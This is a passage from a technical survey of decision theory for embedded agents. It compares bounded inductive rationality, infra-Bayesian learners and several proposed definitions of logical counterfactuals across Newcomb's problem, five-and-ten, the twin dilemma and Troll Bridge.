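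These results depend on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each individual action with a fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, and one-boxing earns more whenever the predictor is accurate enough. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports early experiments in which unmodified learning algorithms arrived at the solution with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can at least act pseudorandomly and someone with their source code can predict the probabilities they use. A learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, but it is not yet known whether this is practical.

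### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, remove untaken actions from the theory altogether. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

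- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent cannot overestimate in the long run, it must earn 1 on average, which means taking the $10 almost always. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless cannot prevent this. Unlike the rich trader, it can influence the agent only by predicting a high reward for some option,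 which the agent then tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. For example, a hypothesis with a wealth of 3 that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.4 loses 0.5 each time it wins, so after five wins it has only 0.5 left and cannot bid 0.9 again. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up to an unlimited amount over time, so it can always accumulate enough to be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

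The main guarantee is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. Against a reliable predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to take one box. A similar theorem covers a predictor that makes mistakes, as long as the agent has no efficient way to predict them. If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent averages at least $900,000.

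This guarantee requires the forecast to match what the agent does in every round, including rounds when it is testing a hypothesis. A predictor that runs the agent's program can do this because the auction is deterministic. In Garrabrant's case the predictor knows only the agent's habit, so an agent that usually takes the $10 would still earn just $6 if it tested the $5 once. The guarantee then gives the agent no reason to change its habit.

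The theory also handles a problem that an ideal Bayesian agent cannot solve. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and would therefore know that the other option was better, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses the best option. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever it is chosen.

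Many theories of learning use a different standard, regret, which compares an agent's reward with what another action would have earned in the same circumstances. An agent generally has to randomise to keep regret low in problems like the one above. Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require randomising, and they object that minimising regret can mean minimising the reward an agent gets. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the contents of the boxes stay fixed in the comparison, a one-boxer has a regret of $1,000 per round and a two-boxer has none.

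When two such agents play a game against each other, each must eventually receive at least the amount it could guarantee by itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that suitable pairs of agents can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives both more than this, including mutual cooperation at 2 each. This does not depend on threats about later rounds, because each agent considers only its current reward. But two given agents are not guaranteed to cooperate. Because the agents consider only current rewards, the theory also does not account for logical updatelessness.

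### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian learner, like the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier, has guarantees only if the true environment is among its hypotheses, which is hard to ensure. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to leave part of the environment unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome across all possibilities consistent with the hypothesis.

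*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly hostile, picks new probabilities each round. A Bayesian agent must assign probabilities to these possibilities, and some assignments favour the first machine. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the guaranteed averages of 0.3 and 0.4 and always plays the second machine, as would a Bayesian agent that treated all the possibilities as equally likely.

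A simple worst-case planner would do badly in Newcomb's problem, because it would assume that the opaque box was empty and take both. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* avoids this by making the predicted policy part of the hidden state of the world. If the agent acts against the prediction, the model treats the result as a logical contradiction, which adds no loss. Let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000:

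| Agent's policy | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0 | Contradiction, 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Contradiction, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes one box. A learner that includes this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy, so minimising it does not favour two-boxing. Treating a contradiction as the best possible outcome resembles the method of Benson-Tilsen's proof searchers, which avoid spurious proofs by trying an impossibly high payoff first.

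The same construction pays in counterfactual mugging, where the worst-case loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing. It also refuses evidential blackmail. But it fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem described earlier. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects that the agent would take both boxes if it saw both full, so it leaves out the million. The agent then never sees two full boxes, so it never contradicts the prediction. A policy of leaving the $1,000 behind cannot rule out this case, so the model gives the agent no reason to adopt it.

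### What the infra-Bayesian agents earned

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent still takes their value into account, as a UDT agent does, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

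10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The expected reward increases with p when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns an average of $9, and always taking both earns an average of $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy and earned the corresponding reward.

This test involved no learning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Any agent that ranked policies by this formula would have chosen the same way. Although Aryal and colleagues say their agent outperforms classical decision theories, they did not run CDT or EDT agents. They argue that CDT would take both boxes, and they accept that EDT would take one. The result shows that ranking policies avoids the trap that Bell and colleagues found, but not that an agent can learn to do this from experience.

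A second experiment did involve learning but had no predictor. One of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better machine also has some chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which takes the action with the highest expected reward, and with Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would by following the best policy for the true world.

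| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
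| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but the agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the greedy agent's, because it kept avoiding a danger that was rarely there.

It is also unclear how far such agents can scale. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that knows a set of hypotheses, each of which only partly specifies what every action leads to. An adversary chooses the rest. For one class of these problems, with linear rewards and constraints, they give an efficient algorithm whose total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks over time. But several small generalisations of this class are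 NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. Even the efficient case is simpler than Newcomb's problem, because the possible outcomes depend on the learner's action and not on its policy.

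## Proposed definitions of "if I acted otherwise", compared across the cases

An agent that decides only once, or that cannot experiment, has no record of what would happen if it took a different action. It has to reason about the consequences instead, so it needs a definition of "if I acted otherwise". Philosophers have a standard definition for ordinary counterfactuals, but it doesn't help an agent that knows its own program.

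### Why the standard account does not help

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactual conditionals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It says that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds where A is true and everything else is as close as possible to the actual world. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make the conditional false, and every conditional with an impossible "if" part (a counterpossible) is true.

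Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, illustrate the problem with a pair of sentences from Daniel Nolan. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On the standard account, it is true that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and also true that if he had secretly succeeded, they would not have cared. Most people would call the first sentence false, since the children would never have heard of his success.

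The same thing happens to an agent in Newcomb's problem. If its program returns "one box", it does so in every possible world. The statements "if it returned 'both', it would get $1,000" and "if it returned 'both', it would get $1,001,000" are therefore both true, so neither can guide a choice. Logical implication has the same defect, which makes spurious counterfactuals possible.

Timothy Williamson defends the standard account, partly by appeal to proofs by contradiction. If there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it, and also composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians use both conclusions to prove that there is no largest prime, and Williamson argues that someone who calls some counterpossibles false will have trouble keeping both. Berto and colleagues reply that the last step of such a proof is still valid on their account,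 since they can still infer that A is false if A would lead to B and B is false.

Their alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Bjerring notes in *On Counterpossibles* that many philosophers have proposed this. The sentence about the children can then be false, because the children do not care in the nearest impossible world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle. Impossible worlds need not obey any law of logic, so a sentence can be true in one while its logical consequences are false.

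This freedom is also the weakness of the approach for decision theory. In one impossible world, the agent's run of its program and the predictor's run of the same program return "both". In another, only the agent's run does. FDT requires the first world to be nearer, but the semantics doesn't determine which one is.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more optimistic. He answers Schwarz's worry that probabilities might break down under an impossible supposition. If an agent supposes both A and not-A, each seems to get probability 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's "not", which may not obey ordinary logic under the supposition, from the theorist's "not", which does. The probabilities then add up correctly in the theorist's language. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which counterpossibles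 to believe by trying different ways of ranking impossible worlds and seeing which lead to good results, but that would bring back the problem of learning about untaken actions.

### Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

CDT supposes only that the agent acts differently, which is logically possible. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, a different action conflicts with the past and the laws taken together. Lewis kept the past fixed and allowed a "miracle", a small violation of the actual laws shortly before the action. Arif Ahmed used this to construct two counterexamples to CDT.

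Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version of the first case with dollar payoffs. An agent who is certain of determinism decides whether to raise her arm. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together determine that she keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

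If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1; if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1, so she should keep it down. But P concerns the past and the laws, so CDT holds its probability p fixed. Raising her arm is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more at every value of p, so if she follows CDT she raises her arm and loses $1.

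In Ahmed's other case, the agent is confident that a deterministic law L is true and can bet on it or against it. Suppose that L is true and she wins by betting on it. On Lewis's account, if she had bet against L, there would have been a miracle, L would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. CDT therefore never rates betting on L above betting against it, however confident she is.

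In the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Jessica Taylor adds a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. The demon should make no difference, because physics is never violated. But an agent that imagines each alternative action as a miracle (a violation of physics) will expect the demon to destroy the universe if it takes any action other than the one it actually takes.

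Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no new definition of the supposition can satisfy a causal theorist in both kinds of case. His proof covers every theory that values an action by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. He uses two problems in which an agent with the same beliefs either raises her hand or does not:

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising her hand is a bet that a deterministic theory D is true, and keeping it down is a bet that D is false. She thinks D is probably true, so she should raise her hand.
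- **Newcomb on the past.** H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. H plays the part of the full box, so a causal theorist wants her to keep her hand down.

Let a be the probability that D is true, supposing she raises her hand. Let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, supposing she keeps it down.

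1. In the first problem, raising her hand wins with probability a. Keeping it down wins whenever D is false, which has a probability of at least d. Raising her hand can be better only if a is greater than d.
2. In the second problem, if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well. Raising her hand therefore wins the prize with a probability of at least a.
3. If she keeps her hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so she wins the prize with probability d. For this to be better however small the bonus is, d must be at least a.
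4. No theory can make a both greater than d and no greater than d.

EDT avoids the contradiction by giving up the causal theorist's answer to the second problem. Causal theorists have looked for other ways out.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems. As an agent deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will take a particular action, and so more confident that a reliable predictor forecast it or that a law implies it. Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken who is initially 75% sure that she will stay there tonight. A predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans further towards staying until she is certain of it. In a Newcomb problem set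 in the same two towns, she could begin with the same probabilities and end up certain that she will go.

This makes the causal theorist's two answers compatible, but the advice now depends on what the agent initially expected to do. If the woman had started out more than 40% sure that she would go to Secaucus, she would have gone and collected $15.

Kment instead combines EDT and CDT. The agent should evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her action, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two valuations, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. This gives the intuitive answers in Ahmed's cases and agrees with CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. But a program that knows its own code and input, both fixed before it chooses, would seem to put all the weight on EDT. It would then have EDT's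 trouble with actions of probability zero.

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, keeps CDT's rule and revises the counterfactuals. He borrows an example from Cian Dorr, in which Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and his career would have been a mistake. That sounds absurd in a debate about whether the law is true. McNamara explains this by arguing that a conversation makes certain questions salient, and that we hold the answers to those questions fixed when we evaluate a counterfactual. When the agent is betting on L, the salient question is whether L is a law. She holds the answer fixed, so under CDT she should bet on L. He argues that his theory also handles the bet on the past.

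This fits how people talk, but a program would need to be given the salient questions, much as an FDT agent has to be given its graph. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes another repair, adding impossible worlds to Lewis's semantics. CDT would then need an account of which impossible worlds are near, as FDT does.

### Putting a constant in the agent's place

In the most direct proposal, the agent imagines a different program in its position. A program U(X) represents the universe and takes the agent's program X as input. To evaluate an action a, the agent constructs a program that returns a in the present situation and otherwise behaves as the agent does. It then works out what U returns when given that program.

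This gives the right payoffs in the five-and-ten problem. The proofs of those payoffs are short and never mention the agent's own search, so the problem from Löb's theorem doesn't arise. PA may still prove odd conditionals about the real agent, but the agent no longer uses them.

A critic agreed that this works but called it "basically CDT", because replacing the agent by a constant is the same operation as do(ACT = a). Whether that description is fair depends on how the universe program U is written. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if the predictor runs whatever program U receives, because the replacement then changes the forecast too, but takes both if the predictor has its own copy of the agent's original code, which the replacement doesn't affect. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent cooperates only if U gives the new program to both players. Whoever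 writes U must therefore find every copy of the agent in advance, which proof-based UDT was supposed to do for itself.

Substitution also changes how other programs respond to the agent. PrudentBot defects against a program that always cooperates. An agent that evaluates cooperation by imagining itself replaced by such a program therefore expects to earn 0 against PrudentBot by cooperating and 1 by defecting. It defects, and misses the payoff of 2 that each would get from mutual cooperation. The proposal's defender accepts losses like this one, arguing that an agent should ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it beforehand.

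The method does better at the troll's bridge. In the probabilistic version, the troll punishes only an agent that crosses because of its chicken rule. A constant program has no such rule, so its crossing is worth 10, and the agent crosses for that reason. In the logical version, the constant program earns 10 if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that acts only on proofs would therefore still have no reason to cross, but one that considered PA probably consistent would cross.

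### Intervening on a logical fact

FDT needs but lacks a version of Pearl's do-operator that works on mathematical facts. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper presenting FDT, also acknowledges this gap.

A 2026 attempt to make this operator precise begins by choosing how to treat observations of an action's effects. Pearl's operator recomputes everything downstream of the action, and the question does not arise for physical causes because an agent cannot observe the physical effects of a choice before making it. In Parfit's hitchhiker, however, the fact that the agent's algorithm pays is logically upstream of the driver's decision, and so of the agent's arrival in the city. By the time the agent chooses, it has already observed a consequence of its own output.

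The operator can keep that observation or forget it. It can also cut the arrows that lead into the agent's output, as CDT does, or leave them in place, as EDT does. The four combinations give these results for a hitchhiker who has made no prior commitment:

| | Keeps what it has observed downstream | Forgets it and recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into its output | Refuses to pay | Pays |
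| Leaves them in place (EDT if it also keeps its observations) | Refuses to pay | Pays |

An operator that makes the agent pay must therefore forget. The 2026 proposal leaves open whether it should also cut.

The harder task is to say when one mathematical fact is upstream of another. The proposal applies the method statisticians use to infer causes from data. Suppose that two programs each run the same long calculation and print a result based on it. An observer who doesn't yet know the answer to the calculation can learn something about one printout by seeing the other. Once the observer knows the answer, seeing one printout gives no further information about the other. This pattern suggests that the calculation is a common cause of both printouts.

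Such patterns do not always determine the direction of an arrow, because different graphs can fit the same probabilities and still disagree about interventions. The proposal relies on real graphs containing enough variables to settle most cases. A more serious difficulty is that the method needs uncertainty, and an agent that has already worked out all the relevant facts gives each of them probability 1, which leaves no pattern to find. The agent could use a logical inductor's earlier beliefs instead, but those may be poor. Alternatively, two facts could count as connected if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove. That definition would apply even to known facts, but it still has to be tested on cases where people agree about what depends on what.

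The resulting decision procedure still requires a person to carry out one step by intuition. An agent that follows it also refuses to pay when Omega asks for money because of a digit of pi, unless the agent has a separate policy of ignoring what it calculates.

If the graph were available, the operator would solve all four main cases. It would set the agent's output without inferring why the agent produced it, so crossing the bridge would not indicate faulty logic. This describes what the operator should do, but it cannot be proved until someone defines the graph.

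### Conditional probability and the money-loss argument

EDT defines "if I did a" as "given that I do a", which needs no graph or substitution. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski defends this definition by arguing that if an agent's expectations about what would follow from an action differ from its conditional expectations, a bookmaker can make the agent lose money for certain.

An example shows how this could work. Suppose that one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 or nothing, the predictor is perfect, and a causal agent currently gives even odds to taking one box or both. Given that it takes both, the probability that the large box is full is 0. But the agent thinks its choice cannot affect the box, so it also thinks that if it were to take both, the probability would be one half. A bookmaker can exploit this gap with three offers:

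1. Before the choice, the bookmaker pays the agent 10 cents for a promise to hand over $1 if it takes both boxes and the large one is full. If it takes one box, the deal is off. The agent uses conditional probability for ordinary bets, so it sees this as free money.
2. The bookmaker also offers an even bet, in which the agent wins 15 cents if it takes both boxes and loses 15 cents if it takes one.
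3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers a ticket that costs 40 cents and comes only with taking both boxes. It pays $1 if the large box is full. The agent now uses its causal expectation, so it values the ticket at 50 cents and includes it in the option of taking both.

If the agent takes both boxes, the promise and the ticket cancel out, and its net result is 10 − 40 + 15 = −15 cents. If it takes one box, it loses 15 cents on the second bet, so the bookmaker wins either way.

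Causal theorists commonly reply to such schemes that an agent that saw the third offer coming would refuse the first, so the loss may show only that the agent failed to plan ahead. The argument also requires the agent to give both actions a positive probability. Even so, it is a reason against using one set of expectations for betting and another for acting. Sam Eisenstat, who had favoured very permissive counterfactuals, came to accept Demski's version of the argument.

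Conditional probability still fails at the troll's bridge, while an agent whose counterfactuals need not follow proofs gets across. Demski proposes that conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in the situations an agent actually meets, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. The two would then differ only under the supposition that the agent has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. Since the agent would cross safely even then, the Löbian argument fails, the proof does not exist, and the two expectations never actually differ.

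A different troll could punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who decides differently from EDT, and EDT does not cross either, so nobody could cross. That may be right, but he rules out a troll aimed at his own proposal more quickly than defenders of proof-based theories could rule out the original one.

He also needs the two expectations to come together through experience, which he shows is difficult. Consider two hypotheses about the same small boxes:

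| Hypothesis | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| The choice cannot affect the box | $10 × the probability of taking one box | $1 more than that |
| The forecast follows the choice | $10 | $1 |

When the agent is undecided, the first hypothesis values taking one box at $5 and taking both at $6. Suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10, as the second hypothesis predicted. This result need not discredit the first hypothesis, because its supporters can say that the box was full and taking both would have paid $11. No observation will contradict them, since the agent did not take both, and anyone who bet that doing so would have paid $1 probably loses the money. The agent can therefore remain a two-boxer despite the evidence of its own payoffs.

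Eisenstat once defended this state of mind as reasonable for an agent that suspects the predictor rewards only experiments. Demski wants a learning rule that excludes it, because an agent should be able to find out what its actions lead to by trying them.

A possible remedy is to refund every bet about an action that isn't taken. Ordinary conditional bets already do this, but traders build them from shares in logical statements, so a proof that crossing causes an explosion fixes their price. Demski would make the refundable bet a basic contract, whose price a proof alone could not move. This abandons the usual formula for conditional probability even where the formula gives a definite answer. In 2021 he had not yet built such a market, and he thought it would probably still need a chicken rule.

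### No fact about it, or different source code

Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers two ways of doing without them. It starts with a robot that learns that its source code is "A", takes action X, and later asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. Since A returns X given the robot's observations, a world in which the robot has code A and takes Y is contradictory.

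Under her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted otherwise. The robot was merely uncertain of its action when it chose. Before choosing, it could look for logical implications of the form "if I take Y, then Q" and act on them. Proof-based UDT takes essentially this approach, so nonrealism leads to the same results, including the need for a chicken rule and the refusal to cross the bridge.

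Taylor's main objection is that these implications depend on who is reasoning and when. Once the robot has finished calculating, everything follows from "I took Y". For another agent with more computing power, this may already be true before the robot acts. That agent then can't say that the robot chose badly, because it finds every claim about the alternative trivially true. One example is the "return Low" program, which proof-based UDT could not evaluate correctly from outside.

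Her second alternative is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y after seeing "A", it would have had a different policy. A program can have only one policy, so its code would have been something else, perhaps "B", and the robot would not have seen "A". This imagined world is consistent, but it differs from the real one even before the choice, because the programmers must have written B. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem no longer counts against taking the $10, because the proof is about program A. An agent that takes the $10 after proving that A takes the $5 would conclude that it is not A.

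Kocurek makes a similar proposal for FDT. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can work like "the president", which might have referred to someone else. An agent can then suppose that its algorithm, whichever one it is, returns a different answer. This is possible, so ordinary semantics can handle it. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most humans, who do not know how they decide, and that it still recommends taking one box. The supposition becomes impossible again if an agent is certain that it would have the same algorithm whatever the output was. Kocurek accepts that this may describe an artificial agent that can read its own code.

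Both versions need a rule for which other things change along with the program. If the same programmers produced the agent and its twin from one file, both players run B in a world where the programmers wrote B, and cooperation looks best. If the change affects only the agent, the twin still runs A and the agent has a reason to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a change of function for much the same reason.

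Demski raises a different objection in the comments on Taylor's post. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which has always yielded 10, and right, which yields 5. To evaluate right, it has to consider worlds in which a program with this experience still chooses right. The most plausible of those worlds may be very unlike the real one. In some of them, right might yield 100, making it look attractive.

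Demski sketches how this could stop the agent from learning. Some programs might contain an exception such as "after ten turns, go right if you have done so at most a tenth of the time". Suppose a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are very rich. Whenever the agent's share of right turns falls to one in ten, going right would show that it is one of these programs and might be in a rich world, so it goes right and never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits he is guessing how such an agent would reason.

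Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, since the agent must imagine that a program built to maximise a payoff chooses the smaller one. She finds it easier to suppose that the program was not a maximiser, and compares the difficulty to the smoking lesion. The comparison counts against her as much as for her, because it suggests that the agent would choose actions for what they reveal about its origins, as a simple EDT agent does.

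A more modest version changes A's code only enough to make it return Y in this one situation. This avoids the exotic worlds and is close to replacing the agent with a constant. Taylor accepts it as one form of her proposal, but notes that a troll could punish an agent for containing such an arbitrary exception.

### Changing the logic

The agent could also keep reasoning by proof, but in a logic where a false supposition does not imply everything. Some logics have this property and so block the unwanted conclusions. The logic must also yield the right conclusions about copies and predictors, and those conclusions depend on what the agent is supposed to hold fixed.

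Taylor has explored linear logic, in which premises are resources that a proof uses up. If a dollar buys either tea or coffee, one can derive either from it, but not both. The logic can therefore express a choice between two options without implying that both happen. She wanted a mathematical framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that a particular program outputs those choices. The agent's representation describes only one world, and the alternatives are part of that representation.

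Chris Leong, commenting on this work, gave it little credit for avoiding the five-and-ten problem. He blamed the problem on the use of logical implication, so he expected almost any other system to avoid it, including bad ones. He preferred a philosophical argument for why a system represents counterfactuals correctly. Taylor answered that solving the problem was never the main purpose and that she had put it in an appendix. When she pointed out that EDT can fail it too, Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had thought.

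### Results in four cases

Unlike the other proposals, linear logic is a language for stating decision problems and does not by itself recommend an action. In the table, the predictor and the twin both run the agent's program. "Argued" marks a result that rests on informal reasoning or on a definition that nobody has yet supplied.

| Proposal | Five-and-ten | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma | Troll Bridge |
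|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication with a chicken rule (nonrealism) | $10 | One box | Cooperates | Stays |
| A constant in the agent's place | $10 | One box if the predictor's copy changes too, otherwise both | Cooperates if the twin changes too, otherwise defects | Crosses (argued) |
| Logical do-operator | $10 (argued) | One box (argued) | Cooperates (argued) | Crosses (argued) |
| Conditional probability with a chicken rule | $10 | One box | Cooperates | Stays |
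| Demski's separate counterfactuals | $10 (argued) | One box (argued) | Cooperates (argued) | Crosses (argued) |
| Source code that varies with the policy | $10 (argued, disputed) | One box (argued) | Cooperates if both programs vary (argued) | Depends on how the code varies |

An agent using either of the two proposals with firm results in the first three cases can infer where its copies are without help, but the same kind of inference leads it to conclude that if it crosses the bridge, its logic is faulty. The proposals under which the agent crosses all block this inference. Of these, only putting a constant in the agent's place can be programmed today, and it works only if a person has already marked every place where the agent's program occurs.

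### Whether the problem comes from looking at the agent from outside

That dependence on a person fits Demski and Garrabrant's suspicion that the five-and-ten problem looks easy only from outside. U(X) has a slot for the agent, but nothing in the real world marks where the agent ends. On a more sceptical view, the whole difficulty comes from applying a question that makes sense for a designer to a program that is part of the world.

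Even the usual notation, which describes a program as a function from observations to actions, reflects the outside view. Demski observes in his exchange with Taylor that this description already assumes facts about what the program would do if it observed something else. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, when the coin has landed heads, someone who denies that there are counterfactual facts can accept that Omega calculates what the agent "would have done" on tails, but has to deny that there is one correct way to calculate it. Taylor disagrees, arguing that a program's output on a given input is an ordinary mathematical fact, whether or not the program ever receives that input.

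The sceptical view may be right about the source of the difficulty, but the agent still has to act. Even a program that does not consider alternatives returns an action, and some part of its code determines which one. If that part compares actions, it must assign values to actions the agent will not take. Determinism does not prevent this, because an agent that has not finished its calculation can compare several hypothetical actions even though only one is really possible.

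Leong suggests that such an agent can model the situation as though it had free will without believing that it does, much as someone might round numbers to simplify a calculation without believing the rounded values are exact. But rounding is safe only when the error is too small to change the answer. In the five-and-ten and Troll Bridge problems, the agent's choice depends on the value it assigns to the action it does not take, so an error in that value could change the choice.
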